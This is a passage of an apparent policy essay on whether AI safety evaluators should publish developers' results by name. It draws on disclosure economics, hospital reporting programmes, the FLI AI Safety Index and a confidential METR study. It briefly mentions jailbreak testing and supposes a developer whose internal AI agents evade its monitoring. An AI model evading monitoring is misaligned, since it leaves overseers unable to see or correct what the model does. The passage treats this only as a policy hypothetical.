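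In Grossman's account, sellers can use warranties to vouch for qualities that are hard to verify. Buyers can reasonably suspect a carmaker that won't pay for breakdowns, even if they can't inspect the engine. An AI developer could likewise offer to compensate customers when its model fails. But most victims of a chemical attack planned with a chatbot's help would not be the developer's customers, so buyers would have little reason to ask for a warranty covering such an attack.

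Buyers may not pay more for a good score on such a test either. Unraveling starts because the best company can charge more once it proves its quality. The people at risk from weak safeguards often have no say in the purchase, as with pedestrian protection in Euro NCAP's early years.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that buyers often can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Buyers therefore judge silence less harshly than they would in Grossman's market, so some firms with bad results keep quiet.

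Buyers also have to notice the silence, which they can't do if the evaluator keeps its invitations secret or lets developers withdraw silently. Some buyers may not know the risk exists. A shop that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions, for example, may never have heard of jailbreaks. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have an adverse effect that only some consumers know to look for. The more consumers are unaware of the effect, the less likely the firm is to disclose.

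A developer can also hide a bad result among good ones. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of results, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer who has time for three results out of ten infers only that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. Developers can do something similar in system cards, because they choose many of the tests they report, and a long document full of results doesn't look as if it leaves any out.

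Competition can also discourage disclosure, even when publishing is free and buyers are rational. An economic model that V. Joseph Hotz helped develop shows that information about quality can make customers more sensitive to price. Competing firms then have to charge less, so even a firm with a good product may prefer to say nothing. Two AI developers with equally strong safeguards might not want customers to know how similar those safeguards are.

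### Whether people read silence as bad news

Even if a developer meets every other condition, buyers still have to draw the right conclusion from its silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the information or on the sender's silence. In theory, receivers should treat silence as very bad news and nearly all senders should disclose.

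Senders in the experiment disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers judged undisclosed information too favorably unless they got repeated feedback, and senders withheld bad news because they expected this leniency.

A simple example shows how much it could matter that some buyers judge silence too generously. Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and publishing is free. Half of the buyers correctly infer the average quality of silent developers, the other half assume it is 0.5, and the market price is midway between the two estimates. Every developer below one-third then does better by staying silent. If all buyers read silence correctly, every developer except the very worst would gain by publishing.

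The experiment suggests that feedback helps, but buyers of AI models get little of it. A customer may use a model for years without learning how it would respond to a terrorist, and outsiders rarely hear about it when AI agents misbehave inside a company. Government purchasers and large firms employ specialists who might be more sceptical than the experiment's players. Journalists could help everyone else interpret a refusal to take part, provided they knew which developers had refused.

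### When a named score is expensive

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) studies voluntary tests that cost something to take. In its model, each company knows its own quality, and the evaluator wants only to inform the public as well as it can. The following illustration uses the model's simplest case.

Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. Taking part in a named test with exact scores costs every developer the same amount, c. A developer of quality t that takes part receives t − c. If everyone below t stays out, buyers value a silent company at the average of that group, t/2. The developer at the margin is indifferent between the two:

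t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

At a cost of 0.1, the bottom 20% stay silent. At 0.4, the bottom 80% do, and silence reveals very little. A silent developer could be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so buyers can't tell a laggard at 0.1 from a good company at 0.75, and they value both at 0.4.

If the evaluator instead publishes only a list of companies that scored above 0.5, the listed companies average 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. Being listed is therefore worth 0.5, more than the 0.4 cost of taking part, so the whole top half takes part. Companies between 0.5 and 0.8 would have refused exact scoring, but they accept a pass mark because buyers can't distinguish them from the best.

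Harbaugh and Rasmusen compare the rules by how much uncertainty they leave the public. They measure this by variance, the average squared gap between a company's true quality and the quality buyers expect. They also consider an "honors" scheme, which publishes exact scores for the best companies and only a pass for those in the middle.

| Publication rule | Who takes part at c = 0.1 | Remaining variance | Who takes part at c = 0.4 | Remaining variance |
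|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Top 80% | 0.0007 | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass list, mark at 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Honors | Top 90% | 0.0002 | Top 60% | 0.011 |
| Nothing | Nobody | 0.083 | Nobody | 0.083 |

Under exact scoring, all the uncertainty is about silent companies, and the variance is 2c³/3, where c is the cost. Under the pass list, the variance stays at 1/48 as long as the cost is no more than 0.5. Exact scores inform the public better than a pass list when the cost is below about 0.31, and worse when it is higher. The honors scheme has a variance of c³/6, which is lower than both when the cost is below 0.5.

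Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, an evaluator who gives everyone exact scores could always convey more information by giving companies in a narrow band near the cutoff a simple pass instead. This loses little information about those companies, because they are nearly alike, and fewer companies stay silent. With other distributions of quality, a plain pass list is sometimes more informative than one with honors.

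The size of the cost matters a great deal. A cost of 0.4 means that taking part uses up 40% of the difference in value between the worst and best possible products. That seems far too high for an ordinary test of a chatbot already on sale. It is more plausible when a company has to open its internal systems, assign staff to help and risk leaking trade secrets. The case for coarse grades is therefore strongest for evidence that evaluators can't get without the company's consent.

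Product labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels were detailed. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. Five mandatory labels is a tiny sample, however, and simple labels are also easier for shoppers to read, so participation may not be the main reason voluntary labels are simple.

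### A pass list under a no-ranking promise

An evaluator could promise not to rank participants and still publish the names of those that passed. If the pass mark were 60, Ash, Birch and Cedar would be listed as equals. Dogwood and Elm would be missing, and outsiders could not tell whether they had failed or declined to take part. In the illustration, buyers would value each missing company at 0.25, a third of what they would pay for a listed one.

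This kind of promise mainly protects middling companies. It spares Cedar an unflattering comparison with Ash but does little for Elm. The objection that a no-ranking promise protects the weakest companies is much more persuasive when the evaluator publishes no names at all, because the variance then stays at 0.083 and Elm can pass for average.

But the list wouldn't persuade Elm to take part. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, a company that expects to fail never applies, since it would pay the cost and gain nothing. That may satisfy an evaluator that wants buyers to avoid laggards, but one that wants to examine the laggards' internal agents, where the danger may be greatest, has to offer them something else, such as full confidentiality.

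The evaluator, rather than the developers, should also set the pass mark. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analyse sellers that don't yet know their product's quality and can pick their own test. Sellers in such a market tend to choose simple pass-fail tests, and a higher standard would make those tests more informative. If developers choose the test, a long list of passes may mean very little.

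A single pass mark may not suit companies with different reputations. A developer everyone already trusts may not bother with a test that can only certify it as acceptable, while a little-known rival might value the same result highly. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that, in such cases, several letter grades can inform the public best. This supports using bands like those of MLCommons, though they would break a strict no-ranking promise.

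### When a duty to publish discourages testing

A law could require developers to publish whatever they find. Unraveling would no longer matter for existing results, but developers might respond by finding out less.

To see why, take a developer that doesn't know its quality on the same scale from 0 to 1, so that buyers who know it hasn't tested value it at 0.5. If it must publish any result, a test is as likely to lower its price as to raise it. Its average price stays at 0.5, so even a small cost would deter it from testing. If it may hide a bad result, testing is more attractive. Suppose half of all developers have tested and buyers can't tell which. Silence is then worth about 0.41. A developer that tests can publish any result above that and hide the rest, which gains it about 0.17 on average over staying silent.

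Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect in a fuller model where firms also set prices. Firms that must publish their results still have some reason to test, because knowing their risk helps them choose a better price, but they test less than they would if they could stay silent. Either rule can be better for society. The public learns more from each test when firms must publish, but firms run more tests when they can stay silent, so the public hears more good news even though the bad news stays hidden.

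Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examined the case where testing costs nothing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. A company that runs 20 tests to find one number for its advertisements does the public little good, so discouraging such testing may be no loss.

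Safety tests also help developers repair their AI models. Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves this out because it treats each product's risk as fixed. A developer deterred from testing loses the chance to make repairs, so deterrence could do more harm than it does in that model. But developers still need to find faults, which gives them a reason to test even when they have a duty to publish the results. I expect deterrence to matter most for risks that a developer doesn't intend to fix.

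Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that closer monitoring reduces selective reporting but also makes firms search for less information. The best policy in their analysis may therefore be to tolerate some selective reporting.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that requiring firms to run tests as well as publish the results would solve this problem if regulators knew exactly which tests to demand, but in practice the rules have gaps. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. Rules for AI would probably have larger gaps because the products change faster.

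An outside evaluator can fill some of these gaps for released models by running the tests itself. For internal models, it needs to know why a developer has declined. Elm may have found that its agents evade its monitoring and want to keep that secret, in which case Elm would learn little new from a confidential evaluation. Or Elm may never have tested for this, and private results could be its first warning. Promising confidentiality is much easier to justify in the second case.

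Elm will say that it never ran the test. That would be hard to believe about a jailbreak test, because large developers routinely run those before a release. It would be more believable about a new kind of test, or from a young company with few safety staff. But the claim could be true and still count against Elm. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have some idea of their own risk, buyers should treat a decision not to test as bad news.

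### When leaders publish their own scores

If a confidentiality promise binds only the evaluator, Ash can still advertise its score of 90, Birch and Cedar can follow, and the unraveling begins anyway. Elm's lawyers can foresee this before they sign, so such a promise may do little to persuade Elm to take part.

The same freedom to announce scores can undo a pass list. At a cost of 0.4, a company with a quality of 0.55 joined because buyers valued everyone on the list at 0.75. If companies can announce their exact scores for free, those above 0.75 will do so. That lowers the average of the others, so more of them announce, until a bare pass is worth only 0.5. Being on the list is then worth only 0.25 more than being off it, which doesn't cover the cost. Middling companies drop out until only the top 20% take part, as under exact scoring. Harbaugh and Rasmusen mention a similar danger, that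 a rival certifier could lure away the best firms by offering them exact grades.

Leaders don't always want to advertise their results, however. Harbaugh and To (2017) show in *False Modesty* that when the audience has some information of its own, the weakest of those with good news have the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can look bad. Companies may withhold good news if the standard is easy or people already think well of them, but they all disclose it if the standard is hard enough or the grading fine enough. A respected developer might not advertise a bare pass on an easy test, but it would probably advertise a score of 90 on a hard one. An evaluator could reduce the temptation to advertise by giving each developer only a broad grade in private, though the developer would then learn less about what to fix.

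The more direct solution is to bind the participants too, as NIST does when it forbids them to advertise their standing. This protects Elm but takes away one of Ash's reasons for taking part. Ash can still run another test and publish that score, because a contract about this evaluation wouldn't cover it.

Silence also creates a problem if a developer lies about its rank. If Dogwood falsely announces that it came first, an evaluator that has promised not to disclose the ranking can't contradict it. The contract needs an exception for correcting false claims, and Elm would want to know before signing how much a correction could reveal about everyone else.

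## Who declines when results will be published by name?

Health care has the best evidence on who declines, because researchers can sometimes see the results that a hospital or insurer chose not to publish. In most of the American programmes below, better performers were more likely to publish. But many good performers also declined, and many hospitals that had stayed out quickly joined after they were offered a modest reward for publishing.

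### Health plans that stopped publishing

In the late 1990s, health maintenance organisations (HMOs), American insurers that also organise their members' care, could choose whether to make their quality scores public. McCormick, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues checked whether plans that published their scores one year did so again the next. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) reports that plans in the bottom third in 1997 were three to four times more likely than others to stop publishing in 1998. Plans in the bottom third in 1998 were almost six times more likely than others to stop in 1999.

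The Los Angeles Times' *HMO Quality Ratings Distorted, Study Finds* reports that a quarter to a half of the plans that had given their scores to the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which ran the comparison, withdrew. Public Citizen, a consumer group, listed 228 HMOs that withdrew in 1998 and 1999.

Quality varied widely among the plans that published. In 1997, 83% of heart-attack patients in the top third of plans received beta-blockers, drugs that save lives after a heart attack, compared with 42% in the bottom third. These figures come from a press release carried by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Himmelstein said in the release that when low scorers withdraw, the published average can rise even if care is getting worse. The average of the five imaginary developers rose in the same way when Elm dropped out.

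Researchers knew how plans scored before they withdrew, but not afterwards. Some plans may have withdrawn because they merged, closed or wanted to save the cost of collecting data, and weak plans may have been more likely to do each of these. Critics told HealthDay that the data were old. The researchers also wanted tighter regulation of the industry. Still, the pattern appeared in both years, and it is what one would expect if a bad public score made a plan less willing to risk another.

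### Hospitals that could see their results first

The American College of Cardiology (ACC) began a voluntary reporting programme in 2014 for angioplasty, which opens a blocked heart artery, and the implanting of defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The college already collected data on both procedures through its registries. Each hospital had 30 days to review its own results in private before deciding whether to display them.

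Most eligible hospitals declined to join the American College of Cardiology's public reporting program. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology* (Castro-Dominguez, Curtis and colleagues, 2022) found that 485 of 1,531 had joined by the end of 2016, and 561 of 1,747 (32%) by May 2017.

The college also held data on the hospitals that declined, so Castro-Dominguez and colleagues could compare the two groups. The college's star ratings measured how often a hospital prescribed the recommended drugs when patients went home, with four stars for at least 95% of the time. For angioplasty, 77% of the hospitals that joined had four stars, compared with 44% of those that declined. For defibrillators, the figures were 30% and 11%. Hospitals that joined also tended to be larger, busier and owned by universities. After adjusting for such differences, the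 odds of joining were about eight times as high for a hospital with four stars for angioplasty as for one with one or two stars (confidence interval 5 to 13).

Stroke hospitals that had won quality awards were also more likely to publish their results. In August 2019, the American Heart Association invited hospitals in its Get With The Guidelines–Stroke registry to publish their results on seven measures, such as giving clot-dissolving drugs in time. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* (Mullen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,582 of 2,423 hospitals (65%) were publishing by June 2021. Of these, 76% had won one of the registry's quality awards in 2018, compared with 38% of the hospitals that didn't publish. To win even the lowest award, a hospital had to reach 85% on all seven measures for 90 days in a row.

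The association made the awards before it announced the programme, so publication can't have caused the difference in awards. Better hospitals must have been more willing to publish. The figures for care in 2021 are harder to interpret. Patients received all the care the seven measures called for in 95.2% of cases at publishing hospitals and 92.3% at the others. That gap could reflect which hospitals joined, an effect of publication, or both.

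The same data can also show how likely a good hospital was to join.

| Measure of quality | Better performers that joined | Other hospitals that joined |
|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty: four stars, or fewer | 372 of 766 (49%) | 111 of 608 (18%) |
| Defibrillators: four stars, or fewer | 121 of 199 (61%) | 287 of 928 (31%) |
| Stroke: an award in 2018, or none | 1,208 of 1,525 (79%) | 374 of 898 (42%) |

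(The cardiology rows count any hospital that joined the programme, even if it published results for only one of the two procedures.)

Better hospitals were roughly two to three times as likely to join, but half of the hospitals with four stars for angioplasty declined. A patient who assumed that every hospital that declined had fewer than four stars would have been wrong about 394 of the 891 that had a rating. Buyers who treat an AI developer's refusal as proof of a bad result could make the same mistake, although a refusal should still somewhat lower their estimate of the developer's performance.

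Mullen and colleagues also point out that a hospital that looks below average among those that publish may still be better than the ones that don't. If Dogwood and Elm both refuse a named test, Cedar comes last in a table of three with a score of 70. A newspaper could then criticise Cedar even though its score is better than both of theirs.

Neither study shows that patients were safer at the hospitals that published. The cardiology ratings covered prescriptions, not survival. In the stroke study, 4.4% of patients at publishing hospitals died before discharge, compared with 3.7% elsewhere, but the difference disappeared once Mullen and colleagues adjusted for patient and hospital characteristics. Publishing hospitals took more transferred patients, so their patients may have been sicker. Mullen and colleagues add that most of the seven measures shouldn't be expected to change patients' condition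 at discharge. A low score on the published measures therefore didn't necessarily mean that a hospital was dangerous.

Better performers are not always more likely to publish their results. Castro-Dominguez and colleagues cite an earlier study of the American College of Surgeons' voluntary reporting programme, which found no link between a hospital's performance and its decision to publish.

### How many take part when results stay private

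The cardiology registry allows a rough comparison of private and public participation, because the same organisation collects the same kind of data for both. More than 90% of American hospitals able to perform angioplasty belong to the registry, which gives them their results privately. Only about a third of eligible members agreed to make those results public.

The member hospitals that declined to publish their results are the best support in these studies for the claim that evaluators lose participants when they publish names. These hospitals had already collected the data, so the burden of measurement can't explain why they declined. If the college had required publication from the start, its registry might have been much smaller.

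The registry might also have kept most of its members, because they had other reasons to belong. During most of the period, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, required hospitals to submit all its patients' defibrillator cases to the registry or an approved trial. Castro-Dominguez and colleagues didn't ask hospitals why they declined, but they suggest that some feared for their reputations, while others didn't know about the website or distrusted the method. The hundreds of four-star hospitals that stayed out had little reason to fear an embarrassing rating. Some may have seen no benefit in publishing.

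Mullen and colleagues cite surveys in which doctors were sceptical of other public reports. In New York State, 90% of the heart specialists who answered one survey thought death rates did not accurately measure a doctor's quality. A hospital whose doctors feel that way may refuse to publish its score, whether good or bad.

Japan's national surgical database sends each hospital's performance results only to that hospital. Gotoh, Miyata and colleagues report in *National Clinical Database feedback implementation for quality improvement of cancer treatment* (2015) that more than 4,100 facilities registered over 4 million cases in three years. For two major operations, on the oesophagus and the lung, it contained about 95% of the cases hospitals had reported to the government.

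The surgical societies agreed to take part on the understanding that the public would not see individual hospitals' performance. But they also required their member institutions to submit data, and surgeons can count only registered cases towards board certification. Requirements that strong might have brought the database to 95% even without confidentiality. An AI evaluator has no comparable power over developers unless a government or large customer provides it.

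### What brought hospitals in

In February 2016, the magazine *US News & World Report* announced that its hospital rankings would give hospitals credit for publishing their results, whatever those results were. A hospital could gain up to three percentage points in the heart category by taking part in the ACC's programme and a similar one run by the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. According to Castro-Dominguez and colleagues, the number of hospitals in the ACC's programme rose from 240 to 376 the following month.

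The magazine offered a similar credit for stroke care in autumn 2019, and participation more than doubled afterwards. The stroke programme was only a few months old, so it would probably have grown anyway. But the other programme was nearly two years old, and its 57% jump in one month is hard to explain as ordinary growth.

The 136 hospitals that joined the ACC's programme that month can't have been firmly opposed to publication if a few points in a magazine's ranking were enough to change their minds. An AI evaluator that assumes every reluctant developer needs secrecy may be offering it to companies that would have accepted a smaller concession. For example, a government department could give bidders credit for completing a named safety test, just as the magazine rewarded hospitals for reporting.

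It is less clear that such a reward brings in laggards. Castro-Dominguez and colleagues don't report how the hospitals that joined in March 2016 compared with earlier participants. At the end of that year, 497 of the 608 hospitals with fewer than four stars for angioplasty were still outside the programme. The credit also matters most to hospitals with a chance of a high ranking. All 48 hospitals in the stroke registry that made the magazine's top 50 for neurology and neurosurgery in 2021 were publishing. A small rural hospital has much less to gain from the credit, just as an AI developer that doesn't sell to governments would have little use for an advantage in bidding. (The stroke study's authors include staff of both the magazine and the heart association, so neither organisation was a disinterested observer.)

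The Society of Thoracic Surgeons gave heart surgery programmes confidential feedback for three years before inviting them to publish their results. About 44% of eligible programmes agreed within the first five years of public reporting, according to Castro-Dominguez and colleagues, who think the private period may have helped surgeons to trust the measures. An earlier evaluation suggested that knowing their own results influenced whether surgical teams published. The confidential feedback may therefore have reassured good performers that publishing was safe and led weak ones to decline. There is no similar programme that went public immediately to compare with, so nobody can tell how much the three private years added to participation.

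Participants seem less likely to withdraw from public reporting if they can see their results before they commit. Only four of the ACC's 561 hospitals dropped out after their first year of public reporting, far fewer than the number of HMOs that left. Hospitals could see their results before joining the ACC's program, so many that disliked them probably never signed up. An AI evaluator that offered developers the same private preview might also have few public withdrawals, because developers with bad scores would already have declined to join.

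### Nearly every Dutch heart centre

Professional societies require Dutch heart centres to send data to a national registry, but each centre decides whether to publish its results. Almost all of them have come to do so, according to *Building a patient-centred nationwide integrated cardiac care registry* (Derks, Medendorp and colleagues, 2024).

| Procedure | First year reported | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
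| Heart surgery | 14 of 16 (2017) | 14 of 15 |
| Heart valve procedures through a catheter | 14 of 16 (2017) | 15 of 15 |
| Ablation for irregular heartbeat | 14 of 16 (2017) | 15 of 15 |
| Angioplasty | 21 of 30 (2017) | 28 of 30 |
| Defibrillators | 5 of 28 (2019) | 12 of 28 |
| Pacemakers | 8 of 72 (2019) | 26 of 72 |

The Dutch centres published patients' outcomes, which are probably more sensitive than the prescribing rates in the ACC's programme. Participation was still high, so publishing sensitive results doesn't always stop people from taking part.

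Several things may have helped. Doctors from the centres sit on the committees that run each part of the registry and choose what to measure. The data also became more complete, which made comparisons fairer. Few centres met the registry's target for complete records in 2017, but by 2021 all 15 heart surgery centres and 24 of 30 angioplasty centres did. Also, once 14 of 15 centres have published, the one that hasn't is much more noticeable than one American hospital among a thousand that declined.

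Frontier AI developers are also a small group, so the Dutch case may be closer to theirs than the American ones are. But the surgery, valve and ablation programmes each already had 88% of their centres publishing when the present registry began, so Derks and colleagues can't show how participation reached that level. The share for heart surgery later rose to 93% only because a merger reduced the number of centres. Angioplasty is the clearest case of growth, with seven more centres publishing.

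Most centres still don't publish their pacemaker results. The pacemaker programme is newer and includes 38 centres that perform none of the other procedures. Derks and colleagues, who work for the registry, don't compare the quality of centres that publish with that of centres that don't, so it's unclear whether the two angioplasty centres missing in 2022 were the worst in the country or just the slowest to decide.

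### Blanks that aren't refusals

A missing result doesn't always mean someone declined. Medicare publishes quality measures for hospices, which care for dying patients, and cuts payments to hospices that fail to submit data. *In Search of Hospice Information* (Rahman and Enguidanos, 2020) examined 1,040 Californian hospices in 2018. At most 448 (43%) had a published result on any of the measures that hospices report themselves, and only about 200 had results from the survey of patients' families.

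Among hospices whose ownership was known, 74% of nonprofits had self-reported measures on the site, compared with 47% of for-profits. For the family survey, the figures were 66% and 18%. Rahman and Enguidanos suspect that some for-profit hospices accepted a penalty to hide poor care. They cite another study, which found that hospices that didn't submit data had fewer nurses per patient and were less likely to be accredited.

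But Medicare leaves out any measure with fewer than 50 applicable cases, and it exempts new hospices from the family survey. A small hospice could submit everything on time and still have no published score. Many of the missing scores probably have these causes, and Rahman and Enguidanos couldn't distinguish them from refusals.

An evaluator could avoid the confusion by publishing the reason for each missing result: the developer declined, withdrew, or wasn't invited, or there wasn't enough data. But it couldn't do this if it had promised that developers could withdraw without public notice, and some might care more about that promise than about rankings.

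### AI companies that get a grade either way

The Future of Life Institute doesn't let AI companies opt out of its AI Safety Index. It collects public evidence about each company, sends the company a survey, and asks a panel of experts to grade it by name on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The panel grades companies even if they ignore the survey. The institute publishes survey answers in full and asks companies not to include secrets.

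The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* covered six companies. Its successors covered seven (*AI Safety Index Summer 2025*), eight (*AI Safety Index Winter 2025*) and nine (*AI Safety Index Summer 2026*). The table gives the simple average of the overall scores in each group. Zhipu AI appears as Z.ai in the later editions.

| Edition | Answered the survey | Average score | Did not answer | Average score |
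|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI | 0.93 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | 1.41 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | 1.32 | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta | 1.46 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 1.87 | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta | 1.03 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 1.83 | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | 0.58 |

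In the first two editions, the companies that answered the survey scored slightly worse on average than those that didn't. Anthropic didn't fill it in either time, but the panel gave it the highest score in both editions, so anyone who took silence as a sign of poor safety would have suspected the top-rated company. In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did point the institute to material they had already published, while OpenAI declined to support the project at all.

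The pattern then reversed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering in late 2025, and by July 2026 the four companies that didn't answer included xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three with failing grades. This looks more like the pattern among the American hospitals, but with only nine companies, one or two decisions can change the averages a great deal.

### How much an answer is worth

The institute scores companies higher for answering, so the two groups' scores partly reflect that choice. In 2024, it lowered the transparency grade by one step for any company that chose not to engage. Transparency was one of six areas, so if all six counted equally, the penalty would have lowered a company's overall score by about 0.06 points, far too little to change the broad pattern.

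The effect was clearer in the transparency grades. Zhipu AI and xAI, the two companies that filled in the survey, each got a C, the highest grade given, although both were among the bottom three overall. Anthropic got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Without the one-step penalty, they would still have got only a C− and a D+, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference.

In later editions, answering the survey was one of the indicators for the information-sharing grade. The answers could also help with other grades, because the survey asked about whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. A company with good but unpublished practices could get credit for them only by answering. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety, so some of the gap in 2026 may be a result of companies not answering rather than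 a reason they didn't answer.

The survey should matter least in the grades for current harms, which depend mainly on how a company's models perform on outside benchmarks, along with public information about incidents and military work. In July 2026, the five companies that answered the survey averaged about 1.8 in this area and the four others about 0.6, almost the same gap as in the overall scores. So the companies that answered probably did have better safety records by the panel's standards. The exceptions were Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer but got a C−, and Meta, which answered but got a D−.

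Two companies changed whether they answered the survey between the last two editions. Meta answered for the first time, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI stopped answering, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The survey may not explain these changes, since DeepSeek, which has never answered, fell further, from 1.02 to 0.47. The institute had also added two indicators and changed some of the panel, and Meta had published a more detailed safety framework.

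Companies may also decline for reasons unrelated to their safety. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute issued calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban may not want to help the institute grade it. In 2025, the institute also warned that its method could disadvantage Chinese companies because it favours voluntary disclosure and self-regulation, which are less common in China. Among Chinese companies, however, Z.ai has answered every survey, under both its names, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have answered none.

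Companies that respond to a survey do not always provide much information. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing by stating that nothing had changed since the previous year. Responding to a survey of about 35 questions, any of which can be left blank, is far less demanding for a company than opening its internal systems to an evaluator.

### Whether confidentiality reached different companies

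If a promise of confidentiality brings in developers that would otherwise refuse, a confidential study should include some that stay away from named assessments. METR's study of early 2026 avoided comparing companies and let them withdraw without public notice. Its four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all answered the Future of Life Institute's survey that spring, knowing that it would grade them by name and publish their answers. The four companies that did not answer the survey, including all three that received failing grades, were also missing from METR's report.

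METR's terms may still have mattered, because its participants shared much more information than survey respondents do. Companies that will answer questions in public might refuse to show their internal models to an evaluator that planned to rank them. METR's report also does not state whether METR invited xAI or Mistral, or whether either took part and then left. But there is no public evidence that confidentiality led the companies with the worst grades to take part.

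Meta is the only participant whose behaviour might support the promise. It did not answer the institute's survey in any of the first three editions, the last of which closed to responses in October 2025. It then took part in METR's study in February and March 2026, and answered the institute's next survey, which went out on 20 April. Perhaps a confidential assessment made Meta more comfortable with a public one, as the thoracic surgeons' three private years may have done for hospitals. But Meta had also reorganised its AI leadership in 2025 and was paying more attention to catastrophic risks, which could explain both decisions.

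## Do weak performers improve when only they see the comparison?

A confidential evaluation could make people safer even if they never see the results. If Elm learned privately that it had come last and then fixed its product, its customers would benefit. Hospitals again provide the best evidence on whether weak performers react this way, because researchers have compared hospitals that received a public report with others that received a private one or none.

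### The Wisconsin experiment

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care jointly, published a report comparing 24 local hospitals. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications in five areas, including maternity and heart care, and ranked them by performance. The report appeared in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to workers' homes.

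Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around it. They randomly assigned Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals either a private report on their own performance or no report. Seven had inadequate data, which left 115 hospitals in all. About nine months later, they asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked the hospitals' results over the two years after publication.

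| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of maternity improvement activities, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number of heart-care improvement activities, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | slightly fewer than two-thirds of 12 |

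Hospitals considered bleeding after delivery a major cause of low maternity scores. The weak hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own maternity results as those in the public report, but they were far less likely to act.

Managers in the public group expected the report to affect their hospital's image but not its market share, and they were right. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients towards better hospitals or away from worse ones. Two years later, people who had come across the report were still better than others at naming the good and bad hospitals. The weak hospitals therefore seem to have acted to protect their reputations. They also expected a second public report, which the Alliance had not issued by the follow-up.

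The experiment's main weakness is that it did not randomly assign hospitals to the public report. The 24 hospitals in that report resembled the others in size and earlier performance, but the Alliance may already have made them more attentive to quality. The Alliance also later set up a fund for improvement projects, and two of the first grants were for maternity care, so money may explain some of the later gains. Only eight hospitals in the public group had low maternity scores. The private reports contained less information about other hospitals, so they were a weak version of private comparison.

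Hospitals were randomly assigned to get a private report or no report, and the results are mixed. Among hospitals with low maternity scores, the private report made almost no difference to how many were still worse than expected after two years. But when Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and how much scores varied, hospitals with private reports improved significantly more than those without, and about as much as those in the public report.

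That last finding depended on one large hospital in the public group, whose rating fell. Without it, the average improvement was 0.69 with a public report, 0.37 with a private one and 0.10 with none. But the case for leaving it out is weak, because a hospital that got worse after a public report is part of the evidence. I think the experiment shows that private reports probably help a little and that publicity probably helps weak performers more.

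A Dutch study better separates the effect of publishing results from the effect of giving hospitals feedback. In 2006, 31 hospitals surveyed their patients, and all received their own results. Health insurers then published the results of 16 without consulting the hospitals. Ikkersheim and Koolman (2012), in *Dutch healthcare reform*, found that patients' experiences improved by about 0.03 points more at those 16 than at the other 15, on a scale from one to four. This gain is small, although they argue that good and bad hospitals differ by similarly small amounts. The insurers also did not choose the 16 at random.

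### Heart surgeons who compared notes

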